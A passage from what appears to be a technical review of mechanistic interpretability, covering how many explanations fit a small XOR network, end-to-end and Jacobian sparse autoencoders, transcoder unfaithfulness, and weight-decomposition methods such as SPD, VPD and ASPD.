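Most of this evidence concerns the features-first order. Méloux and colleagues tested both orders on networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

Starting with circuits, they tried every subset of neurons and connections and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, but often more than one gate fit. For example, if a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are true, it is an OR gate with a cut-off at 0.25 and an AND gate with a cut-off at 0.75. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

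The researchers started with the algorithm and tested only two ways to compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. The other checks for "B but not A" or "A but not B". Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons.

The researchers repeated the search with networks of different widths. The table gives the median number of explanations, leaving out networks where they found none.

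| Neurons in each hidden layer | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for an algorithm. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them to one either.

XOR on two inputs is an easy target because it has only four cases, whereas real networks face many more constraints. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but it levelled off after four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These results don't establish how many explanations a language model has, but they show that thousands of explanations can pass the standard tests for the same network.

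Algorithm-first searches in larger networks have a related weakness, because a sufficiently flexible map can fit almost any algorithm.

### Whether one correct set of units exists

Williams and colleagues argue that the best way to divide a network may depend on whether the goal is to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

Their view is persuasive about levels of detail, such as organs and cells in biology, and it makes feature splitting look less like a failure. But it doesn't cover most of the conflicts above. Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data for the same purpose, don't describe different levels, and neither do two incompatible circuits for XOR.

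A pragmatist can accept those conflicts too, if each explanation serves its purpose. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a list of the features a model truly uses. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable as long as researchers say what the explanation is for. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. For readers who want a unique explanation, they suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a causal reason for each part of the network an explanation leaves out.

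The pragmatic view works best when researchers can directly test whether the units serve their purpose. SHIFT removed gender information from a classifier, and its success didn't depend on having the network's own units. The view works less well when the purpose is to show that something is absent. Some researchers have hoped that a complete list of features would let them check that a model will never lie. But if a third of the latents in one dictionary appear in no other, each dictionary is probably missing readable features that another run would have found, so failing to find a latent for lying is weak evidence that the model has no such feature.

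Peng and colleagues give a reason to keep looking for a single set of units, at least for common features, and the seed experiments don't rule one out. But nobody can identify good units from one layer's activations alone, whether good units are the ones that help with prediction and intervention or the ones that make the whole network's graph simple.

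## Dictionaries trained on downstream effects

The loss of an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) depends only on one layer's activations. Since 2024, several groups have changed the loss so that it also depends on what the network does with those activations.

### Matching the network's output

The most direct way is to put the SAE inside the network and judge it by the final output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues do this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. During training, the reconstruction ĥ takes the place of the activation h, and the later layers run on ĥ with their weights fixed. The loss for these end-to-end SAEs is:

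loss = KL(output from ĥ, output from h) + λ‖z‖₁

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next word. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero only when they are identical. The second term is the usual penalty on the code z. The loss has no term for reconstruction error, so ĥ doesn't have to resemble h as long as the output stays the same.

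In the coloured shapes example, the ordinary loss favoured a "red square" latent (a penalty of 1.41λ) over separate latents for "red" and "square" (2λ). If the later layers use only colour, the end-to-end loss favours a dictionary with latents for just "red" and "blue", which leaves out the shape without changing the output and has a penalty of λ. But if the later layers use colour and shape separately, both of the original dictionaries still reproduce the output perfectly, and the dictionary of combinations still has the lower penalty. The end-to-end loss therefore helps to remove information that the network ignores, but it doesn't settle how to divide the information that the network uses.

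End-to-end training can also favour a reconstruction that produces the right output through a neuron the network doesn't use. In the earlier three-neuron network, the activation is (x, 0, x) and the output is −2h₂ + h₃, so the output is x and the second neuron is dormant. An end-to-end SAE could rebuild the activation as (0, −x/2, 0), which also gives an output of x. When x is positive, this takes a latent of strength x/2 instead of x, so the sparsity penalty favours using the second neuron over the third.

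Braun and colleagues anticipated detours and trained a second version with an extra term:

extra term = β × average over later layers k of ‖ĥ_k − h_k‖²

Here h_k is the original activation at layer k, and ĥ_k is the activation there when the network runs on the reconstruction. If the three-neuron network passed its values on to further layers, as a residual stream does, those layers would contain (0, −x/2, 0) instead of (x, 0, x), and the extra term would penalise the difference. But a residual stream also carries information that nothing uses, and the extra term once again rewards the SAE for representing it.

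The table compares three SAEs trained on the residual stream in the middle of GPT-2 small. Braun and colleagues chose them because they disturbed the network's predictions by similar amounts. The last column shows how much each SAE raises the network's loss above its normal value of 3.14.

| What the SAE has to match | Active latents per position | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
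| Activations at its own layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about 2.5 times as many active latents as the one trained only on the output. Many of them must have represented patterns that hardly affect the network's predictions. A larger dictionary or more data did not noticeably help. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

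The SAEs trained only on the output seem to have changed how later layers computed it, because the activations there were much further from the original ones. Runs with different random seeds also learned quite different latents, so many dictionaries must give nearly the same output. With the extra term, the activations in the last few layers were about as accurate as with an ordinary SAE, and separate runs learned similar latents. In an automated test, these latents were at least as easy to interpret as ordinary ones.

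*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) argues that a short period of fine-tuning is enough. Its SAEs train on the ordinary loss for 475 million tokens, and the KL term is added only for the last 25 million. LeCun and colleagues trained their handwriting systems in a similar order, first on isolated characters and then on whole words.

### Making the connections sparse

A dictionary could also take account of the computation by making the connections between latents sparse. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two SAEs together, one on the input x of an MLP and one on its output y. They then measure how strongly each output latent depends on each input latent:

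J_ij = rate at which output latent i changes as input latent j changes

The table of all these rates is called a Jacobian. The loss is:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) × sum over i and j of |J_ij|

Each SAE keeps only its k strongest latents, so the loss needs no separate penalty on the codes. With k = 32, at most 1,024 connections can be non-zero on any input. This limit also makes the method practical, because with 32,000 latents on each side, the full Jacobian would have about a billion entries for every position in the text. Training a pair of these SAEs takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

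On the language model Pythia-410M, a moderate λ greatly reduced the number of strong connections, with only a slight loss of accuracy. When λ was too large, the reconstructions got worse, almost entirely in the output SAE.

As a control, Farnik and colleagues repeated the training on networks with random weights. The connections were sparser in the trained networks, and the new penalty made more difference there. This suggests that the method detects something the network learned. The control is useful because, according to an earlier study they cite, automated interpretability scores for ordinary SAEs are about the same on random networks as on trained ones.

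A rate of change describes only small changes, so a latent with a rate near zero might still have a large effect when it changes a lot. To check this, the researchers lowered input latents, whose median strength was 2.5, by 1. For 97.7% of pairs, the rate predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly. However, the method handles only one MLP at a time, and its loss does not depend on later layers.

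The new penalty also doesn't necessarily favour "red" over "red square". Suppose an output latent has the value 1 whenever the shape is red. On a red square, separate "red" and "square" latents would have connections to it of strength 1 and 0. A single "red square" latent would have a connection of strength only 0.71, so the penalty would be lower. A penalty on every connection in the circuit would favour separate latents, but a Jacobian SAE penalises only the connections that are active on the current input, so the connections from "red square" and "red circle" are never penalised together.

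Both SAEs still have to reconstruct the activations, including any patterns that the MLP ignores. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training dictionaries on vectors called centroids instead. For each input coordinate, the centroid adds up the rates at which all the outputs change with that coordinate. A coordinate that affects no output has a centroid value of zero, however much it varies. Walker and colleagues report that this gives sparser and more useful dictionaries for some image models.

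However, centroids leave out some of what the network uses. If raising a coordinate raises one output and lowers another by the same amount, the two effects cancel in the centroid. If a network's output is 3 times a coordinate, the rate is 3 whatever the coordinate's value, so the centroid contains no information about that value.

### A latent for one data point

Transcoders already take one step of the computation into account, and *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests whether this helps them find the right units. It uses a transformer whose MLP has 8,192 known units. Each unit has an input direction, which helps determine when it is active, and an output direction, which it adds when active. Transcoders recovered these units better than SAEs trained on the MLP's output, on every measure and at every sparsity level tested. The SAEs' latents had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37 to 0.47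 with the true output directions, even though the SAEs had enough latents to match those directions exactly.

A transcoder can still predict the right outputs by the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note, demonstrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

An input of 0.5 gives 0.5 + 0, and an input of −0.5 gives 0 + 0.5. Each coordinate in the training data was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A sparse transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the layer's own units, with one unit for each coordinate's positive values and one for its negative values.

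Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical. The repeated input was p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), and the transcoder learned a latent for it:

contribution to y = p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

For example, let λ be 1 and b be 2. On the repeated input, p·x is 3, so the latent has the value 1 and contributes exactly p, which is the right output. On most other inputs, p·x is below 2 and the latent is off. The original layer has no equivalent of this latent and treats p like any other input.

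The sparsity penalty favors the new latent because it handles p alone, while the layer's own units would need three active latents. The transcoder also tilted the latents for the first three coordinates so that they stayed off on p. Whether such a latent appeared depended on the product of how often the input was repeated and how strong the sparsity penalty was. A similar pressure applied to the word-segmentation program that stored "what'sthat" as one word.

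The mistake becomes visible when the input changes slightly. On (0.8, 1, 1), the layer returns (0.8, 1, 1). The new latent has the value 2.8 − 2 = 0.8, so if the other latents stay off, the transcoder returns (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). Inputs like this are rare, so the error barely affects the training loss. But someone reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the first input coordinate affects the second output coordinate.

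### Matching the layer's Jacobian

The Jacobian reveals this mistake even on the repeated input itself. For the first three coordinates at p, the layer's Jacobian is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The new latent makes all nine entries 1. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference:

penalty = ‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between entries, which here is 6. Calculating every entry would take a lot of compute in a large network, but training can estimate the sum by comparing how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in random directions. In the toy model, this removed the latent for p, although some latents for the separate coordinates remained slightly tilted.

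A transcoder can partly get around this penalty too. For example, a latent with the value ReLU(x − 0.99) is only 0.01 at x = 1, so its sparsity penalty is tiny, but its derivative there is 1. A transcoder could use such latents to correct its Jacobian while its main latents still produce the output by the wrong mechanism. Olah found that a sparsity penalty closer to counting active latents helps significantly.

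Even without cheating, a perfect match to the Jacobian may be undesirable if the layer uses superposition. Suppose that two neurons share two features, a and b. The first neuron reads a + 0.2b and writes A + 0.2B, and the second reads a − 0.2b and writes A − 0.2B. When only a is present, both neurons are active, and together they connect a to A with strength 2. They also connect b to B with strength 0.08, only because the features share neurons. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would reproduce this side effect. Olah thinks that transcoders should match the Jacobian better than they do now, but not perfectly.

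In real models, the match is poor. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of MLPs and their transcoders. In a late layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B, it was about 0.3. Nearly all of that similarity came from latents that closely copied a single neuron of the MLP. Without them, it was about 0.05.

This measure favours copies of neurons, because an MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron. By Olah's argument, a latent that correctly recovered a feature spread over many neurons might also match the Jacobian imperfectly. But Shabalin and Piotrowski have other reasons to doubt the remaining latents. In most of their training runs, more than half of the latents that reappeared with a different seed were copies of neurons. In one common type of transcoder, many of the other latents had stayed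 close to their random starting directions.

They also compared transcoders with a simpler replacement that kept only the most active neurons and applied a learned linear correction. This replacement reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than the transcoders but preserved the model's predictions better. Some of what the transcoders learned apparently had little effect on the predictions, as with the ordinary SAEs that Braun and colleagues tested.

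But the transcoders did detect some two-word phrases that neurons missed. For 76% of the phrases in one set, the latent that best detected the phrase responded most strongly to a text containing it. For neurons, this was true of almost none of the phrases. It remains unclear whether the model itself treats those phrases as units.

### Transcoders that correct one another's errors

A transcoder can predict its own layer's output by the wrong mechanism, so one might instead train transcoders on the model's final output, as Braun and colleagues did with SAEs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a four-layer language model, replacing all four MLPs with transcoders.

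They trained the transcoders in two ways. In one, every transcoder read the original network's activations. In the other, each read activations that already contained the errors of the transcoders before it. A transcoder that computed exactly what its MLP computes would do equally well in both settings, so the researchers tested each version in both. The table shows how much the network's loss increased from 2.71 with ordinary transcoders that each replace one MLP.

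| Trained on | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Activations with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | as low as 0.32 |

Each version did well in the setting it was trained in and very badly in the other. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained on inputs with errors learn to compensate for those errors. For example, if the first MLP adds 5 but its transcoder adds only 4, the second transcoder can add an extra 1. The final output is right, but the second transcoder misrepresents its own MLP, and its extra 1 becomes an error when it runs on the original activations.

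Transcoders trained one at a time, with the rest of the network left intact, were more robust. Each increased the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 on its own, and all four together increased it by 0.56 to 0.99. These transcoders were also trained on the final output, so the damage came mainly from training several transcoders together.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared how coherent the latents were by showing a language model several texts that activated a latent and one that didn't, and asking it to find the odd one out. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to match their own layer's output, did about as well as the weight components the researchers had developed as an alternative. Transcoders trained on the final output did worse than those components.

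The usual training also gave more consistent results across seeds. The average similarity between each latent and its closest match in another run was 0.81 for ordinary transcoders, compared with 0.44 for those trained on the final output. For cross-layer transcoders, the averages were 0.61 and 0.35.

At the same number of active units, transcoders trained in the usual way increased the network's loss more than the weight components did. Training transcoders on the final output removed this disadvantage when they were tested in the setting they were trained in.

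Global training in handwriting recognition had similar benefits and risks. Training on whole words gave the recogniser evidence about unlabelled letters, but also allowed it to collapse and ignore its input. Here the frozen network prevents collapse, because a transcoder that ignored its input would change the output and raise the loss. But the loss doesn't rise if one part makes a mistake and another corrects it. This is a fault in interpretability, because researchers want to know what each part of the original network does, although it helps in handwriting recognition, where the user only wants the right word.

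Cross-layer transcoders can also miss intermediate steps in a computation. Each latent helps predict the outputs of several later MLPs, whether or not the network computes those outputs directly from what the latent reads. Suppose a network computes u from x, v from u, and the answer from v, each in a separate MLP. If all three depend on x in a simple way, one latent that reads x can predict them all, and the resulting circuit leads from x to the answer in a single step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical network with a known circuit, and shows that common sparsity penalties can encourage it. The short graphs that make cross-layer transcoders attractive may therefore sometimes omit steps that the network takes. In the graph about capital cities, for instance, the shorter cross-layer version alone can't show whether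 the seven Copenhagen latents it merged were redundant copies or successive steps.

One remedy is to mix original and replaced layers during training. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, used transcoders to represent how fine-tuning had changed the MLPs of a 28-layer language model. Their loss compares the final output and the activations at each layer, as in the second version of Braun and colleagues' method. They also add a "bridging" term, for which they run the original network up to some layer and the replacement from there on, or the reverse, and penalise any change in the output.

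When Hu and colleagues left out the bridging term, the activations stayed close to the originals, but replacing only some of the layers changed the output much more. Even small errors in the activations can therefore strongly affect the layers that take them as input. With the bridging term, replacing some of the layers always changed the output less than replacing all of them, so the layers no longer seemed to depend on one another's errors. This is an easier test than the one Bushnaq and colleagues set, because these transcoders represent only the changes from fine-tuning and the rest of each MLP stays in place. The bridging term also covers only mixtures that switch once between the original and the replacement, out of about 268 million possible mixtures for 28 layers.

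## Decomposing the weights

Since January 2025, a group at Apollo Research and later Goodfire has been dividing up a network's weights instead of its activations.

The simplest part of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, which consists of two vectors, u and v. Applied to an activation x, it gives:

output = (v · x) u

A rank-one weight component measures how much of the direction v is present in the input x and adds that much of the direction u to the output. Researchers say that it reads v and writes u. The component therefore already describes one step of a mechanism. An SAE latent is only a direction, so researchers still have to work out which weights produce it and which respond to it.

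But there are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum of such components. Suppose a later neuron responds to red, so its weights read only the "red" direction. The obvious choice is a single component that reads red, but two components that read (red + square − circle)/2 and (red − square + circle)/2 add up to the same weights. The table shows what each of them reads on the four coloured shapes.

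| Input | Single component | First of the pair | Second of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Blue circle | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

On red shapes, the pair acts like a unit for red squares and a unit for red circles. On blue shapes, the two cancel. Both accounts give the neuron the right value every time, so the weights alone don't determine the units any more than the activations do.

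### Faithful, minimal and simple

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed three criteria for choosing the components into which a network's weights are decomposed. The components should add up to the weights, as few as possible should be necessary on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. The criteria apply the minimum description length principle to the parts of the network that an input uses.

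Their example is a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered over several layers, but together they form one component. When the network doesn't use the fact, removing that component should leave the output unchanged.

This suggests defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Car or cat" would then be a feature only if the network had a mechanism for that combination, which answers Olah's objection to counting any function of the input as a feature. The definition makes features depend on the network's computation, so applying it requires a way to tell which components the network uses on a given input.

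Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method in the same paper, estimates this with gradients. It gives every component a value for every weight in the network. For each input, it estimates how much each component affects the output, keeps the few with the largest effects, and trains those few to reproduce the output by themselves. Other terms in the loss make the components add up to the original weights and penalise complicated components. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also had to match activations inside the network, because the components could otherwise produce the same output by a different computation.

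APD was tested on small networks whose correct components were known. One network stored 5 features in 2 dimensions and another stored 40 in 10, with one column of weights for each feature. APD recovered the directions of the columns almost perfectly, although its components were 7% to 11% too small. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split up a matrix, could have found at most 2 components in the first network and 10 in the second. A third network used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. APD found a component for each function, though some components also computed part of another function.

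APD was impractical for anything larger. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, and researchers have to decide in advance how many components an input should use. Gradients can also be poor estimates of the effect of removing a component.

### Testing components by removing them at random

Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) dealt with all three problems. Its method, SPD, divides each matrix into rank-one components. For a matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, a component has 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for a full copy of the matrix. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

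SPD also learns an importance g, from 0 to 1, for each component on each input. If g = 0, removing the component fully or partly does not change the output. During training, SPD multiplies each component by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A component with g = 1 therefore always stays at full strength.

A second penalty pushes the importances towards zero. Without this penalty, the program could reproduce the network perfectly by setting every importance to 1, and would learn nothing about the network. This is another version of the collapse problem in handwriting recognition.

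The importance penalty has the advantage of discouraging SPD from splitting components, whereas a penalty on the strength of SAE latents can encourage splitting. Under a squared penalty, replacing one SAE latent of strength 1 with two identical latents of strength 0.5 lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.5. If SPD splits a necessary component into two halves, both halves are still necessary, so the penalty rises from 1 to 2.

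SPD recovered the correct components in the same kinds of small network that APD had, and in two harder ones that APD could barely handle. It hadn't been tried on a whole language model.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They call the new version adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components and a remainder Δ:

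W = sum over components c of u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

At every position in a text, each component has its own importance g_c and a mask m_c:

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

Here r_c can be any number from 0 to 1, and the mask multiplies the component, as in SPD. The remainder always has an importance of 0, so the network should work with or without it.

The loss has five terms. The first two measure how much the masks change the network's predictions, using the same KL divergence as end-to-end SAEs.

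| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging values of r that an optimiser can find |
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output under random values of r |
| Importance | The sum of g^p over all components and positions |
| Frequency | The sum of g^p × log₂(1 + s), where s is the component's total g^p over the batch of text |
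| Remainder | The average squared size of the entries of Δ |

The power p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. The higher value makes training easier at first, and the lower one comes closer to counting the important components.

The adversarial term is included because random masks rarely include the most damaging ones. When the researchers left it out, an optimiser could find masks that made the network's predictions worse than random guessing while changing only supposedly unimportant components.

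The frequency term encourages VPD to split components that do two unrelated jobs. Suppose a component is important at eight positions, four for each job. Splitting it in two keeps the total importance penalty at 8 but lowers the frequency penalty from 8 × log₂ 9, or 25.4, to 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or 18.6. The researchers justify the term by description length, since a component that the network uses more often has to be stored more precisely to keep the total error small, but they arrived at the formula mostly by trial and error.

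The importances come from a separate transformer that reads all the activations entering the weight matrices. Based on the dimensions given, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It also takes in later words in the text, which the language model can't. VPD therefore relies on a large, unexplained network to determine which components the model is using. The reconstruction terms limit how much this network can distort the explanation.

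### Why every combination has to work

Bushnaq and colleagues show, using a decomposition that amounts to a lookup table, that it isn't enough for the output to stay the same when all the unimportant components are removed at once.

One could invent a component for each text in the training data that produces the right output on that text by itself, and give it an importance of 1 on that text and 0 on all others. A final component, equal to the original weights minus all the invented ones, would have an importance of 0 everywhere. The components would add up to the network's weights, and on each training text the only important component would give the right output. But anyone could build this lookup table from the network's inputs and outputs, without looking at how the network computes anything. Like the vocabulary that treated "thedog" as a single word, it fits the training data perfectly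 but is no use for new examples.

The table fails if the unimportant components have to be removable in any combination. When the model processes one text, keeping the component for another adds unrelated weights that spoil the output. VPD would have to mark many more components as important, and the table would lose its advantage.

The same requirement distinguishes the two accounts of the neuron that responds to red. On a blue shape, removing both members of the pair leaves the neuron at 0, but removing only one leaves it at 0.5 or −0.5, so both are important there. Over the four inputs, the pair has a total importance of 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6, while the single component has a total of 2. The importance penalty, unlike the SAE loss, therefore favours "red" over the two combinations. This is still a preference for a shorter account, but the pair's effects both count towards its length even when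 they cancel.

The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one text and another set explains it on a second text, keeping both sets should work on both texts. Explanations of bracket closing and of pronouns could then become parts of a larger account of the network.

It should also prevent the splitting that affects sparse dictionaries. To test this, the researchers trained VPD with half, one, two and four times as many components as in their main experiment. The number of components that were ever active stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of active latents grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. When the researchers compared a smaller transcoder with a larger one, 57% of the smaller one's latents resembled more than one latent in the larger. For the smallest and largest VPD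 runs, the figure was 2.7%.

These results are good evidence that VPD has a natural stopping point, at least on this network, but weaker evidence that it finds the same components each time. When the researchers changed only the random seed, the average similarity between a component and its closest match was 0.48 for the write directions and 0.52 for the read directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. The similarity was 0.28 for the two directions together. Ordinary transcoders agreed much better across seeds.

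Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a space of equally good decompositions. If so, VPD hasn't solved the identifiability problem, although it has ruled out some bad decompositions. The stable number of components doesn't show that the decomposition is unique, because different decompositions can have the same number of components.

### What VPD found in a language model

The main experiment started with 38,912 components for 24 attention and MLP matrices. By the end of training, 9,972 were still in use, and an average of 205 were important at each position in the text. The table shows how well the network predicts the next word when different components are present. The last column shows what fraction of its training the original network had completed when it reached the same loss.

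| Components present | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows that the difference between the losses is substantial, even though the numbers are close. With only the important components, the network predicts text about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. The components may therefore explain the simpler behaviour that networks learn early better than they explain what this network learned later.

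Unlike the transcoders trained on the final output, VPD did about equally well in every setting the researchers tried. When it replaced only the MLPs, the loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42.

Searching for the worst masks still turns up damaging combinations. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing all 50,277 possible tokens with equal probability would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so the masks found after 320 steps make the network confidently wrong.

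Some sensitivity is unavoidable in a network with superposition. Suppose that 100 inactive mechanisms each add noise of 0.01 or −0.01 to the output. Their sum is typically about 0.1 in either direction. An optimiser that removes only the 50 negative ones leaves noise of 0.5, although the network isn't using any of them. When the researchers evaluated VPD, they therefore made the optimiser use the same masks on many texts, so that it would find general faults instead of fitting the noise in one text. They think that better robustness is possible but don't know how much is enough. Until they do, it is hard to tell how safely one can combine the explanations of many texts.

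VPD also divides up attention in a way that earlier circuits couldn't. In the second layer, one query component and one key component, each with weights spread over several heads, together make the network attend to the last few words. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent words, while removing any other query component had little effect. A circuit with one node per head would have divided this behaviour among several nodes.

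Tracing whole circuits remains difficult. After "< u , v", the network correctly predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. A circuit of 14 components makes the same prediction when all other components are removed, and removing two of the 14 from the full network reduces the probability to 0.046. But the circuit fails completely under adversarial masks. For the shorter text "< u", where the network also predicts ">", a circuit chosen to withstand such masks had 162 components. A small circuit can therefore include important steps and still leave out most of the computation.

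Because the components are parts of the weights, researchers can edit them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues found a component that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed its write direction so that the network would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". The edit worked, but an adapter, a small addition to the weights learned by ordinary training, had fewer side effects when it was trained on 947 examples. With only 10 examples, the adapter had fewer side effects than the edit near the emoticons but more in the rest of the text. The researchers also chose this task because a few components seemed to deal only with emoticons. The experiment is evidence that they understood what this component does, but it is only weak evidence that this is a good way to edit networks.

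### Learning features and weights together

VPD divides the weights without using a dictionary of features. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) learn the features and the weight components together. Ideally, they would test how removing each feature affects each component, and vice versa, and favor components with only a few strong connections. With 36,864 of each, that would mean testing 1.36 billion pairs at every training step, so their method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), instead pairs each feature with one component from the start.

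An encoder turns the residual stream r into a sparse code z, with about 32 active latents at each position. The code has two uses:

r̂ = decoder applied to z

ŷ = sum over active latents c of (v_c · x) u_c

The first line rebuilds the residual stream, as in an SAE. In the second, x is the input of the weight matrix, and each active latent switches on the weight component with the same number. The result should match the matrix's real output, y. In its basic form, the loss is:

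loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖r − r̂‖²

ASPD measures the first error at the matrix's output, so training doesn't depend on a signal from the end of the network. Cao and colleagues think this is why ASPD works better than VPD in large models.

The researchers compared the methods on one matrix from Gemma-2-2B and one from Qwen-3-8B. The transcoder in the table is a special case of ASPD in which the same direction switches a component on and determines what it reads. The first two columns give accuracy on the odd-one-out test used earlier for transcoders, where guessing would give 0.20. For the last two columns, the researchers deleted components to change a chosen latent in a separate SAE, then measured that latent's share of the total change in the SAE's latents, relative to deleting random components.

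| | Odd one out, Gemma | Odd one out, Qwen | Precision of edits, Gemma | Precision of edits, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.62 | 0.57 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.29 | 0.60 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

ASPD's components are much easier to interpret than VPD's here. But the transcoder did better than ASPD on two of the four measures, so the advantage over VPD doesn't come only from learning features and weights together. The edits were also very imprecise in absolute terms. On Qwen, only about 5% of the change fell on the chosen latent, with the rest spread over the others.

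The comparison may be somewhat unfair to VPD. Cao and colleagues used the same importance penalty for all three of their models, although VPD's developers describe this penalty as one of the most sensitive settings. But an automatic adjustment for sparsity didn't help, which makes poor tuning a less likely explanation. The Qwen results also come from decomposing a single matrix, not the whole model.

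Cao and colleagues decomposed a whole network, GPT-2 small, by dividing its 72 attention and MLP matrices into 442,368 components. They then looked for the known IOI circuit, using the sentence about Mary and John. They found a component for repeated names in a layer 3 head and one that detects repeating sequences in a layer 5 head. Both feed into components of a layer 8 head that helps to stop the network from answering "John". Removing one query component and one key component from that head greatly reduced its attention to the second "John".

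This adds detail to a circuit whose nodes were whole heads. ASPD's training used no information about that circuit, but the researchers used it to choose which heads and positions to examine. They found no component specific to "Mary". In the head that copies the answer, the important components promoted women's names and suppressed men's, which wouldn't help the model choose between two women's names.

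### Does the pairing assume the answer?

Giving each feature its own weight component looks like the joint inference that the circularity requires. In alternating re-estimation, better units lead to better boundaries, and vice versa. ASPD could work similarly if errors in the matrix's output changed the features as well as the weights.

They may not, because the latents switch components on or off, and a switch has a derivative of zero except at the point where it flips. Unless training substitutes another gradient, the output error can adjust the weight components but not the code that selects them. The code would then learn only from the residual stream, like an ordinary SAE, and the components would have to fit whatever features it found.

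Even with a suitable gradient, the loss can favour the wrong units. For example, if ASPD may use only one latent per input, it can learn a latent for each combination of colour and shape. For the matrix that reads only red, it can then give "red square" and "red circle" identical components that both read red, and set the components for blue shapes to zero. This reproduces both the activations and the matrix's output perfectly. Separate latents for colour and shape would need two active latents per input, which the limit rules out.

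The two identical components add up to twice the original matrix. Subtracting both to delete "red" would reverse the neuron's response instead of removing it. VPD would penalise this decomposition, because switching on both components doubles the output on red shapes. ASPD doesn't require the components to add up to the weights or to work in every combination.

Cao and colleagues tried adding these requirements to the transcoder version, and its scores mostly got worse. On Qwen, accuracy at finding the odd one out fell from 0.60 to 0.36 with the first requirement and to 0.22 with a random version of the second. They still think the second could be valuable and acknowledge that it is designed to prevent splitting. Their decomposition of GPT-2 contains many components for "token after a name", only a few of which seemed important. They suggest that this could be splitting or that the components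 could have subtler meanings.

The pairing also makes some findings true by design. In the GPT-2 experiment, the query, key and value matrices of a layer share one code, so components with the same number always switch on together. Component 1178's response to "John" in both the query and key matrices is therefore not independent evidence that the network uses "John" as a unit. The effect of removing the components is better evidence.

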